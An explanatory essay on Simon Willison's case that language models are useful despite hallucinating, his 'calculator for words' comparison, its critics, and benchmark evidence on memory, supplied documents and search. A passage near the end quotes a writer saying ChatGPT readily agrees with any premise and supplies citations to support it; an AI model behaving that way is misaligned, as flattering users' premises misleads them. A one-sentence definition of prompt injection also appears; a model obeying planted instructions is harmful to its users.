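# Simon Willison on why language models are useful despite their flaws, and his "calculator for words" comparison

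## Who Simon Willison is and what the dispute is about

Simon Willison is a British programmer and blogger who writes about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He co-created Django, a framework that many websites run on. He later made Datasette, a tool for publishing and exploring data, and llm, a program for using language models from the command line. In September 2022 he coined the term "prompt injection" for an attack that plants instructions in text a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. He posts almost daily, and his yearly summaries of the field, collected as *LLMs annual review*, go back to 2023.

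Willison has argued since 2023 that LLMs are useful even though they make things up. When the programmer Thomas Ptacek published an essay called *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Willison (2025) wrote that its frustrated tone captured how it sometimes feels to argue online that LLMs are "actually really useful". Ptacek's friends, some of the smartest people he knows, think AI is a fad like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed a few years earlier. Other critics accept that the models work but object to how companies built them or to what the companies promise.

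### How a language model writes, and why it makes things up

An LLM is stored as a large file of numbers. In *Talking Large Language Models with Rooftop Ruby*, a podcast transcript, Willison (2023) mentions keeping several on his own computer, most of them 7 or 13 gigabytes. Given some text, a computer uses the numbers to calculate a probability for every token that might come next (a token is a word or part of one, about three quarters of a word on average). It picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Chatbots write every essay and program this way.

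The numbers come from training. Developers run the model over terabytes of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the numbers according to how much probability it gave the actual next token. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. Suppose the text reads "The first man on the moon was Neil" and then "Armstrong". A model that gave "Armstrong" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Willison pairs the moon landing with "Twinkle twinkle little star", and a model completes the fact and the nursery rhyme in the same way.

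This is why language models make fluent mistakes. Every sentence of the training text has grammar and tone to learn from, while a particular fact may appear twice or never. For an obscure court case, the training text has many examples of what a citation looks like (two surnames, a volume number, a year) but perhaps no citation of the case itself. When a user asks about the case, the most likely next tokens still form a citation. A statement or code reference that a model invents and presents as real is usually called a *hallucination*. It reads like a correct answer because the same process produced it.

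Chat is a variation on this. In Willison's account, the software writes a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model continues it from where the assistant's next line begins. That dialogue is the model's *context*, the text it uses to answer. The model's own output also becomes part of the context. He uses this to explain why telling a model to think through a logic puzzle step by step could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The model could build on the steps it had already written.

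Users can also add text to the context, for instance by pasting in an article and asking a question about it. This leaves the file of numbers unchanged but changes the probabilities, because the article's names, dates and phrases are now part of the text that the model is continuing. The answer should then rest only on the text in the context, rather than on what the model retained from training. The model can still garble the article or fill a gap in it from memory, but the user can check the answer against the article. In 2023 ChatGPT could take in about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words. Current models can take in whole books, and search tools can add pages to the context without the user pasting them.

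Willison said in that interview that an LLM can only predict the next word, and he called the appearance of understanding a "party trick". His description leaves out the later rounds of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Since the interview, developers have greatly expanded this training and connected the models to search engines and to computers where they can run code. As a result, the models of 2026 can do far more, though they still hallucinate.

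### Four complaints about LLMs

People who argue about LLMs tend to conflate four claims: that the models are useless, that they are unreliable, that companies made them unethically or do harm with them, and that the industry oversells them. A person can accept the last three and reject the first, as does Molly White, who made her name as a critic of cryptocurrency. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she finds the tools handy for some things, but sees a "yawning gap" between what they do and the stories AI companies tell, and is not sure that a "kind of useful" tool justifies the harm.

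Complaints about the harm language models do often assume that the models are good at something. Students couldn't use a chatbot to cheat on their homework, for example, if it couldn't write a passable essay. Unreliability makes a tool useless only if finding its mistakes takes more effort than the tool saves, and Willison says that for many tasks it doesn't. A product can also be decent even if its advertising makes absurd claims.

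Willison rejects only the claim that LLMs are useless. In the 2023 interview he said that he used them several times a day, and that they write code very effectively and poetry terribly. He also called the ethical concerns "enormous", mentioned the electricity used in training, and said that many people who used to hype crypto had moved on to AI. That December, Willison (2023) quoted the technologist Danilo Campos's warning that saying "AI is useless" destroys a critic's credibility with everyone whose own experience of the tools disproves it.

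### Ed Zitron's case

The warning matters only if somebody believes that LLMs have no real use at all (blanket skepticism). The obvious candidate is Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and has called AI a bubble since 2024. In *The Generative AI Con*, published in February 2025, he went through the citations in a report by Deep Research, an OpenAI product that browses the web and writes up what it finds. He found one trade article cited repeatedly, along with forum posts and pages written to attract search traffic. He concluded that the models behind such products are "exceedingly mediocre, deeply untrustworthy, and ultimately useless".

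That is blanket skepticism, but near the top of the same post Zitron grants that LLMs "have use cases" and complains of being tired of writing that sentence.

Zitron's later statements lean toward the concession. In Bateman and Zitron (2025), *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he allowed that LLMs "on their face are not a bad idea". His host, Jon Bateman, had used ChatGPT to work out whether he and his wife should file their taxes jointly, giving it his own figures and checking that the results made sense. Zitron replied that this was just a better kind of search, that relying on it for tax advice terrified him, and that such uses didn't justify the money. With a web page, he argued, the reader can at least see that an accountant or the Mayo Clinic wrote it. He said a friend, a nuclear safety physicist, had asked ChatGPT how to put out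 certain chemical fires and had several times received instructions that would have caused an explosion. This is good evidence that the models were unreliable, and perhaps that they cost too much. It doesn't show that they are useless, since a better kind of search would be useful.

In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) writes more directly that LLMs "can be useful" for speeding up small units of work, but that their cost is inexcusable. His own experience with them is limited to half an hour of trial and error to fix his son's Minecraft add-on, and three or four occasions when he pasted in a crash log and got an answer.

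Zitron argues mostly about cost. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?* (2026), he imagines a firm that pays $240,000 a year for flat-rate subscriptions for 100 engineers. If the supplier charged by use, and each engineer used $30 worth a day, the bill would pass $1 million. He acknowledges that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the average at $6 a day, at which the firm would save money. He counters with a few heavy users, one of whom reported spending $200 to $300 a day, but a few heavy users are weak evidence about an average. His argument is also about price, not usefulness, and engineers who got nothing from the tool would be unlikely to use it so much. His remark in IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’* (2026) that "there really is no future for this tech" also concerns money, since he was explaining why he expects the data-center boom to end badly.

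In *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, April 2026), Kelsey Piper accuses Zitron of piling up "layers of skepticism". She says he doubts that AI has any uses, that the uses have economic value, that the revenue is real and that companies will build the data centers, until it is impossible to sort the plausible doubts from the others. Zitron seems to believe that today's AI has no economic value, she writes, but he "never directly says" so. He asks what tasks AI agents perform and answers "Who knows!" Piper's own list includes reproducing academic papers and finding out which books in a set the school library lacks and where they are cheapest. She pays $100 a month for Claude and thinks she gets comfortably more than that back. A commenter under the article objected that her $100 is beside the point if society as a whole pays more than it gets. That is a fair reply to anyone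 who thinks the investment is sound, but it doesn't show that AI is useless.

Zitron has been wrong about AI progress. Piper quotes his claim from the summer of 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and points out that answers of GPT-4's quality have since become about a thousand times cheaper. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* collects similar claims, including a statement from January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu adds that Zitron often contradicts himself and admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

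Piper wants Zitron to stay skeptical but accept that programmers pay for coding agents (models that write code, run it, read the errors and try again) because the agents help them. She then wants him to ask whether coding alone is a large enough market to pay for the planned data centers. She thinks the answer is probably no for anyone pessimistic about further improvement. She also cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that OpenAI made money from running its GPT-5 model, but not enough to recover the cost of training it before the next model replaced it. An investor could worry a lot about that and still believe that customers find the product useful.

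Nick Heer is harsher in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*. He argues that a skeptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers, and that Zitron's thinking is now closer to conspiracy thinking. Yet Heer describes Zitron's default position as "more-or-less that it has little use", which seems about right. Zitron has called the models useless when angry, but his actual argument is that they are not useful enough for what they cost. Willison's case for usefulness does not refute that argument.

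### Two camps or nine

In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided the critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those, including himself, who think it is "real and dangerous". His article, Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, cited as evidence that AI was real ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter-trillion dollars that tech companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and a list of uses, such as piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. Newton argued that the first camp focused on AI's failures while engineers were extending what it could do.

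According to Newton, the "fake and sucks" camp believes that LLMs cannot become superintelligent, that improvements are slowing, that the limits are permanent, and that investors will never get their money back. This is an odd summary, because a person could believe all of it and still use ChatGPT every morning. Newton associated the view with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of LLMs, while admitting that Marcus doesn't exactly say that AI is fake and sucks. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that Newton never engaged deeply with his arguments about the models' limitations.

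Benjamin Riley replaced Newton's two camps with nine groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). He writes about AI in education and considers himself part of the movement he was describing.

| Riley's group | Some of the people he names | What they mainly argue |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | LLMs match patterns well but are weak at reasoning and at novel problems |
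| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Fluent language is not the same as understanding |
| Skeptics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | Machine imitation may damage human culture |
| Education skeptics | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Students will skip the effort that teaches them |
| "The DAIR wing" | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Technology has long served oppression, and AI is the latest case |
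| "The neo-Luddite wing" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on labor |
| "The Princeton school" | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI can do harm, especially in prediction, but will not kill everyone |
| Technical AI skeptics | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser | The models' abilities and odd failures are worth understanding |
| Gary Marcus | Marcus alone | Several of the above |

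For each group except Marcus, Riley asked whether its members think that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven of them. Education skeptics, for example, worry about the temptation to cheat, which wouldn't exist if the technology were fake. He answered "Kind of" only for Zitron's wing. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and the blog *Pivot to AI*, whose authors Riley puts in the same wing.

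Riley listed Willison among the technical skeptics as "Programmer (I think?)". He noted that some people in this group might resist the word "skeptic" because they mainly want to help others understand how the tools work. He included them because explaining what goes on "under the hood" makes the technology less mysterious and so encourages skepticism. Willison (2024) quoted the description of the group and wrote that it "sounds right to me", accepting the skeptic label although he is one of the more persistent defenders of LLMs' usefulness.

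## The "calculator for words" comparison and its critics

Willison set out his view of which jobs suit an unreliable model on April 2, 2023, in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (2023). He thought that many people were making a mistake by using ChatGPT as a search engine. His argument has four premises:

1. ChatGPT gives a convincing answer to any question, including questions about facts it has not retained.
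2. It cannot have retained every fact in its training text, because the model is too small.
3. Where people disagree about the facts, a search engine lets the user compare versions and their sources, while a model may return a kind of average.
4. Developers train language models to work with language, and the models are very good at it.

He concluded that anyone who wants a model to work with specific facts should paste them into the prompt. The model then operates on that text much as a calculator operates on the numbers someone types in. He granted that relying on the model's memory "works just fine" for many queries.

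### Why a model cannot hold every fact

Willison drew on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang for the size premise. Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy labeled all three 14.13 in perfectly sharp print. To save space, the copier had stored a single image for patches that looked alike. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly compresses the web, keeping an approximation of the text and filling the gaps with grammatical sentences. In a passage that NextDraft's *Blurred Speech* reprinted, he added that this also helps to explain hallucinations. Willison (2023) called the analogy "brilliant" on the day the essay came out.

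Willison's own example was LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta that fits in a 3.9 GB file. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports training it on a trillion tokens. At about four bytes a token, that is some 4 TB of text, or roughly 1,000 times the size of the file. Text is repetitive, and the best compression programs can shrink English to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, but the compressed text would still be about a hundred times the size of the file.

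Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity directly in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the file). LLaMA 7B is far larger, with 6.7 billion parameters, but if the same figure holds, it can store about 3 GB.

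This shows that a model must lose most of its training text, but it doesn't show which parts are lost. LLaMA 7B retained plenty of common knowledge. With no documents to consult, it correctly answered 50% of the questions in one trivia test, but only 17% of those in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

The premise still holds, although models have grown enormously since 2023. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, covering facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions. The share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of the model's size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better training can improve a small model's reasoning, but that a model has to store a founding year because it can't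 work it out from anything else. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations and one real piece of their work. However, a large model now retains facts obscure enough that many users will seldom ask for anything it lacks.

### Answering from memory and from supplied text

Willison listed uses that fit the comparison, including summarizing an essay, answering a question about some paragraphs, extracting facts from an article, suggesting titles, and rewriting text to sound "punchy" or "sardonic". He also recommended LLMs as a thesaurus for someone who can only describe the word they want, and for "fun, creative, wild stuff" such as business advice illustrated with sea otters who run a kayak rental shop.

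One of Li's examples shows how supplying the text can help. For three years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges, which presumably looked right to anyone who hadn't taken part. If the user had instead pasted in the organizers' list of challenges and asked the model to group them by topic, the model could have copied the real names, and the user could have caught an invented one by searching the list. The user would still have to find the list, but the model would save them the work of sorting it.

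Some of Willison's uses don't fit his own rule. People who use a model as a thesaurus don't paste in a dictionary first, and his suggestion to ask how Alexander Hamilton would rebut an argument depends on what the model retained about Hamilton. The thesaurus use works because people can usually recognize the right word. The Hamilton request is harmless as a game but would be risky in a history essay. So the test is whether the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, and pasting in the source is one way to make that possible.

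Pasting in the source does not guarantee a faithful answer either. Willison explained in the same post that chatbots such as Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard ran a search and copied the results into a hidden part of the prompt, which had the same effect as the user pasting them in. He had seen both add "made-up things" to text that should have come entirely from the results.

### Repeatability and scope

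Andy Baio, a blogger and technologist, pointed out that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, while an LLM gives a slightly different reply each time. Willison called this "a very good point" and added it to the post.

The variation comes from how the software picks each token. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The software normally draws one at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, the most likely word's chance rises from 60% to 78%, and as *T* approaches zero, the software picks that word every time.

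A low temperature therefore removes most of the variation, but it doesn't make the answers true. If a model gives "Sydney" the highest probability as the capital of Australia, it will name Sydney every time. But ten differently worded summaries of an essay can all be accurate. Variation does harm when some of the replies are wrong, because a user who asks once can't know whether they got a correct one.

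Anthony Bucci made a broader objection in *Word calculators don't add up*, which Willison (2023) quoted that December and added to his original post. Bucci wrote that a calculator has a "well-scoped set of use cases" and behaves as expected when someone presses its buttons, while chatbots have "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases".

Willison published no rebuttal alongside the quotation, and Bucci seems right about the product. ChatGPT takes a request to summarize an attached report and a question about an obscure court case in the same box, and answers both in the same confident prose. A calculator at least shows an error when someone divides by zero. But the lack of a built-in scope is also why users need advice like Willison's. He wrote that LLMs "look much, much easier to use than they actually are", and in his list of uses he tries to give them a scope that the software doesn't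 enforce.

### Altman's calculator

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the phrase ten weeks after Willison's post. On June 12, 2023, he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that education had a new tool, "sort of like a calculator for words", according to The Star's *Homework will ‘never be the same’ says ChatGPT founder* (2023). He repeated it at Harvard in May 2024. The Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that he recalled people wanting to ban calculators because students would cheat, and that he called that reaction overblown. Teachers had been comparing ChatGPT with calculators since its release, so Altman may well have arrived at the phrase without reading Willison.

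Willison used the comparison to tell users what to paste into a prompt, while Altman used it to argue that people would panic about ChatGPT and education would adapt, as had happened with calculators. But Altman accepted that take-home essays would change and that schools would have to teach and grade differently.

Celeste Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, was answering this second kind of argument. She had heard a speaker on a panel say that generative AI is like a calculator and "just a tool", and she connected the remark with Altman. She doesn't mention Willison. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, lists five differences:

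- Calculators do not hallucinate or persuade. Anyone who types in 888 ÷ 8 gets 111.
- They do not raise fundamental ethical dilemmas, such as the treatment of the workers who screen training data.
- They do not undermine people's autonomy by offering to make their everyday decisions.
- They do not have social and linguistic biases, whereas chatbots favor mainstream English.
- They do one narrow job, while a chatbot may be an editor, a programmer and a "boyfriend".

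Calculators turned out to be fairly harmless partly because they did one thing and did it correctly. LLMs do many things and make mistakes, so the history of calculators is poor evidence that LLMs will be harmless too. Rodriguez Louro worries that the comparison makes LLMs sound harmless and so excuses their makers from audits and accountability.

Most of the list doesn't affect Willison's advice. A data center's use of water, for example, has no bearing on whether to paste an article into the prompt, and he gave the advice because models hallucinate. Two of her points do apply to the uses he lists. If chatbots "reword, mislabel, or erase" other varieties of English, as she writes, someone who asks for a more "professional" version of an email may get a more American or British one. And a person who always asks for a summary gets less practice at reading, even if the summary is accurate.

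The next month Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, defended part of the comparison in an article that ScienceAlert republished. He agreed that it can hide the more troubling aspects of AI, but argued that LLMs really do calculate how people use language. English speakers say "strong tea" and find "powerful tea" odd, though nobody taught them a rule, and an LLM reproduces such preferences from statistics. Milak concluded that generative AI is "always just calculating" and has no access to the things the words describe.

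That is a claim about how the models work, and it fits Willison's warning, since a sentence can read as normal English and still be false. But it is weak evidence of how useful the results are. A weather forecast is also just a calculation, and people judge it by how often it is right.

### Tests of memory, documents and search

If Willison was right, models should answer more accurately when they are given the facts than when they rely on memory. The closest to a direct test is the FACTS set of benchmarks, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for 15 models on short factual questions answered from memory, requests about a supplied document, and questions for which the models could use a search tool. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for five of the models.

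| Model | From memory | From a supplied document | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 58.3 | 67.9 |

All 15 models scored higher with search than from memory, and 11 scored higher with a document. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, was one of the four that did worse with a document. Taken at face value, that result would count against Willison's comparison.

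But the columns aren't comparable. A memory question requires one short fact, such as a singer's home town, while a document request requires a long response that fails if a single claim lacks support. If a response makes 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported, it has only a 67% chance of passing (0.98 to the power of 20). A score of 69% could therefore mean that only about 2% of claims are unsupported.

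The document scores are also noisy. Two LLMs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response stuck to its document. On a sample of 320, they matched human raters only 72% and 76% of the time. A judge that approved everything would have matched about 80% of the time while catching no errors.

The search result is better evidence. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so the remaining questions should be hard to answer from memory, but the models did better on them. In an earlier trial on one group of the questions, older Gemini models got 30% right without search and 38% with it. This is a fair comparison, but it shows only a small gain. Scores have risen a little since. Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79% from memory and 86% with search.

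The benchmark also supports Bucci's complaint about expected behavior. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the memory questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4%. Someone used to GPT-5 mini admitting ignorance will be badly misled if they expect the same from Gemini 3 Pro.

*HalluWorld* (2026) comes closer to testing reading on its own. It put a dozen models through grid worlds, chess positions and command-line tasks, and asked them about what they had observed. The best models made almost no mistakes about information directly in front of them, but they still made mistakes when they had to predict what an action would cause or remember things, which here seems to mean earlier observations in the same task. So pasting in a page and asking what it contains is about the safest thing a user can do with a model, and asking a question that requires it to combine many pages is less safe.

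Summaries come first on Willison's list, but they can overgeneralize in ways a user can easily miss. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries of scientific texts with the originals. It counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped the limits on who or what the study covered, turned a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion, compared with 31 of the summaries of those abstracts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3 70B.

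Some of these changes hardly matter. One summary counted against the model because it said coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said "did not". Others could mislead a doctor. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, and LLaMA's summary called it an effective and safe treatment for them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each broader claim was justified, so their counts measure how often summaries departed from the source, not how often they were false.

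For 100 full medical articles, the odds that an LLM summary contained a generalized conclusion were nearly five times the odds for a summary written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse overall. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%, so Baio's point about randomness has some practical importance.

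The models in this study are now old, and they differed so much that the results may not apply to current models. But the type of error matters for Willison's advice, because a user who checks a summary for invented facts may not notice that the model has left out "over 26 weeks". Asking for the exact sentence that reports the result is safer.

### Willison changes his mind about search

Willison (2025) concluded in April, in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now*, that LLMs could do research on the web, a question he had been asking for over two years. He wrote that the 2023 products invented too many details to be trusted. OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models could search while reasoning, look at the results and search again, and he hadn't yet spotted a hallucination. He still expected mistakes, but thought he might skip his own fact-checking for "lower-stakes tasks". In the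 Hacker News discussion *AI assisted search-based research works now*, he explained that he tries to keep track of what LLMs fail at and notice when that changes.

By September he had dropped the old warning. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (2025), he wrote that "Don't use chatbots as search engines" had been great advice for several years "until it wasn't". When a Starbucks in Exeter station had no cake pops, ChatGPT found the company's allergen guide and established that other British branches sold them. A forum post claimed that Wikipedia had started as a copy of *Encyclopædia Britannica*, and ChatGPT traced the claim to a 2006 project, five years after Wikipedia's launch. He called its attempt to map some riverside caverns "a bit of a miss", and described the tool as competent but "not entirely trustworthy".

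This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2023 Willison had already described a search tool as a way of pasting text into the prompt automatically. The model is still working on supplied text, but models have become much better at choosing pages and keeping to their content.

Willison's evidence is a few weeks of mostly idle questions, and he could spot only the errors he checked for. On the FACTS search questions, 19% of o3's attempted answers were incorrect, as were about 15% of GPT-5's. Those questions were deliberately hard, and the models should do better on everyday ones. Still, the figures support his decision to keep checking answers when the stakes are high.

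Better search also brings a different kind of mistake. In September 2025, Willison discussed an example from Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy (*36 posts tagged “ai-assisted-search”*). Google's AI Mode usually handled a false claim about an old photograph correctly, but occasionally repeated it. Caulfield argued that the wrong answers were not hallucinations, because the model had accurately summarized web pages that were wrong. He recommends asking a follow-up question about the evidence for and against the claim.

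Others doubt that the models can weigh evidence. One reader in the Hacker News thread on Willison's September post (2025) agreed with him about finding sources but thought LLMs struggled to evaluate them, for instance on whether Obamacare had worked. Willison also quoted the writer Ben Stolovitz, who uses LLMs to find papers he has missed but distrusts them as librarians, because ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations to support it. This is a serious limit on the new advice, because a one-sided question can produce a one-sided list of sources even when all of them are real.

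As a safeguard, Willison checks which searches the model ran, and he complains when Google's products hide them. The searches show only part of how a chatbot chooses its sources. In August 2026 he reported figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbot answers, showing that the share of ChatGPT searches confined to a named website had jumped from under 0.5% to 16 or 17% on August 8. Ten days later Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit. Willison tried to find out whether OpenAI had changed its secret instructions to the model, but could not.

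## Whether a tool that makes things up can be useful

Five days after comparing ChatGPT to a calculator, Willison (2023) gave newcomers a blunter warning in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. He wrote that ChatGPT states falsehoods as if they were facts, and that this was a serious bug nobody had managed to fix.

Many people replied that a program cannot lie, because lying requires an intent to deceive. In an online exchange, Carl M. Johnson told Willison that the word "lie" encourages people to think of the model as a person. Willison agreed that LLMs have no intentions or opinions, but he kept the word. He thought the most direct harm the models did was to mislead their users, and that a newcomer would immediately understand "ChatGPT will lie to you". He also pointed out that "hallucinate" and "confabulate" come from human psychology too.

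Another participant in the thread objected to the word "bug" because developers train the models to produce believable text, so a model working as designed will sometimes produce false statements. This seems a better objection than the one about intent, because people expect a bug to go away once somebody fixes it. But someone about to copy an answer into an essay should check it first, whichever description is right.

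In the same post, Willison called ChatGPT "astonishingly useful" for purposes other than finding facts. He listed four jobs he had recently used it for, including reading temperatures off a video of a thermometer. He could have done all of them himself, but they would have taken so long that he wouldn't have bothered.

A tool that makes things up can be useful in this way only if some of its mistakes are easy to catch and, on some tasks, it saves more time than the user spends catching them. Nobody in this dispute denies that models make mistakes, but Willison's critics question how many of the mistakes are easy to catch and whether users can tell if they have saved any time.

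### Invented code and hidden bugs

Willison's strongest example is programming. In the 2023 podcast interview, he called LLMs "almost immune to hallucinations in code", because code that relies on something invented fails when someone runs it. In March 2025, he responded to developers who had lost confidence in LLMs after a model invented a function or a whole software library. He argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025) that the real risk is code that runs but does the wrong thing.

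Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that adds up March's invoices. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error message, which the owner can paste back to the model. If the code leaves out invoices dated March 31, it runs and prints a believable but wrong total. Willison wrote that mistakes of this sort "happen all the time". LLM code also tends to have sensible names and convincing comments, which can lull a reader into trusting it. He recommends trying the program out, because reading code can't prove that it works. The shop owner could add up one month's invoices by hand and compare the totals.

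His rule about invented code has an exception. If models keep inventing the same library name, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name, and the program will install it without any error.

Chris Krycho, a software engineer, replied a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He accepted Willison's ranking of the errors but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that whether a function exists is about the easiest thing to get right in programming, since anyone can look it up. A model that gets it wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so the developers' loss of confidence was "exactly the right response". Krycho took no side on whether LLMs are useful overall, but he thought that if Willison was productive with them, it was because Willison had already lost confidence in them and checked everything.

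Krycho is right that a visible error is evidence of hidden ones, but the strength of that evidence depends on what caused the error. Collin Donnell, who hosted the podcast, had seen a model invent functions for a less common library by copying the names from a related one. That is a good reason to distrust the model's other code for the same library, but a weaker reason to distrust its code for a popular one. Willison had suggested that developers who gave up over an invented function had barely tried to learn the tools, and that some were looking for an excuse. Krycho shows that they could have had a good reason, but he doesn't show that they were right to give up, because people can benefit from a tool they distrust if its output is quick to check.

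Many developers say that a tool that makes things up isn't useful, and that if they have to review every line they might as well have written the code themselves. Willison retorted that such people were "loudly declaring" that they had neglected the skill of reading other people's code. That may be true of some of them, but a programmer who knows a program well can often change it faster than they could read somebody else's change, however good they are at reading. Willison also says that the code must be tested, so reading is only part of the job. The programmer who writes as Glyph goes further, saying in a March 2026 post that "Code review is not for catching bugs." Willison's retort therefore doesn't show that reviewing code takes less work than writing it. Whether it does depends on the programmer and the task.

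### When checking is worth the time

Whether an error-prone model saves time depends heavily on how long its output takes to check, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Someone spends 5 minutes writing a prompt and 10 minutes checking the result, which is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, they do the task by hand. The expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes, so the model saves 27 minutes on average despite its errors. If checking takes 40 minutes and the result is right only half the time, the expected time is 5 + 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than doing the task by hand.

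More generally, the model saves time if prompting and checking together take less than *P* × *H*, where *P* is the chance of a correct result and *H* is the time the task takes by hand. Even a model that is right one time in four would save time on this task if a check took less than 10 minutes.

Suppose the checker misses one wrong result in ten, instead of catching them all as assumed so far. In the example with the 10-minute check, they would then redo 27% of the tasks by hand and leave an error in 3%. The expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.27 × 60 = 31.2 minutes, plus 3% of the time it takes to fix a missed error. If the fix takes five hours, that adds 9 minutes, and the total is still well below the 60 minutes needed to do the task by hand. If it takes 16 hours, using the model saves no time. People also make mistakes when they write code by hand, so only the additional errors count against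 the model.

Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, proposed a similar formula for firms deciding whether to pay for these tools:

FF = (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*)

*W* is the time needed to write a prompt, *I* the wait for an answer, *C* the time spent checking it, and *E* the price of the answer converted into working time. If the fraction is above 1, the firm loses time. Glyph assumes that the user keeps prompting until the result is right, which takes 1/*P* attempts on average, instead of finishing the job by hand after a failed attempt. Without *I* and *E*, the task with the 10-minute check has a fraction of 15/42, or about 0.36, and takes 21 minutes, compared with 33 if the user finishes by hand. The task with the 40-minute check has a fraction of 1.5 and takes 90 minutes, compared with 75.

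The two methods always agree on whether the model saves time, but repeated prompting makes both the gains and the losses bigger. Repeated prompting also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a failure suggests the task is hard for the model, so it is probably wise to give up after a couple of tries.

In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with the model takes 5 minutes of writing, 1 of waiting and 5 of checking. The fraction is 0.49 if the model needs two attempts, 0.98 if it needs four and 1.22 if it needs five. Glyph calls these numbers absurdly generous to AI, and thinks that in practice *P* starts at 50% and goes down from there.

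That limit is an assumption, and coding agents weaken the argument in another way. Suppose an agent makes the four attempts and tests each one, so the user writes one prompt and checks one result. The total is 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 minutes, and the fraction falls from 0.98 to 0.31. This works only if the tests catch the failures, and Glyph insists that an expert must still check any work that matters.

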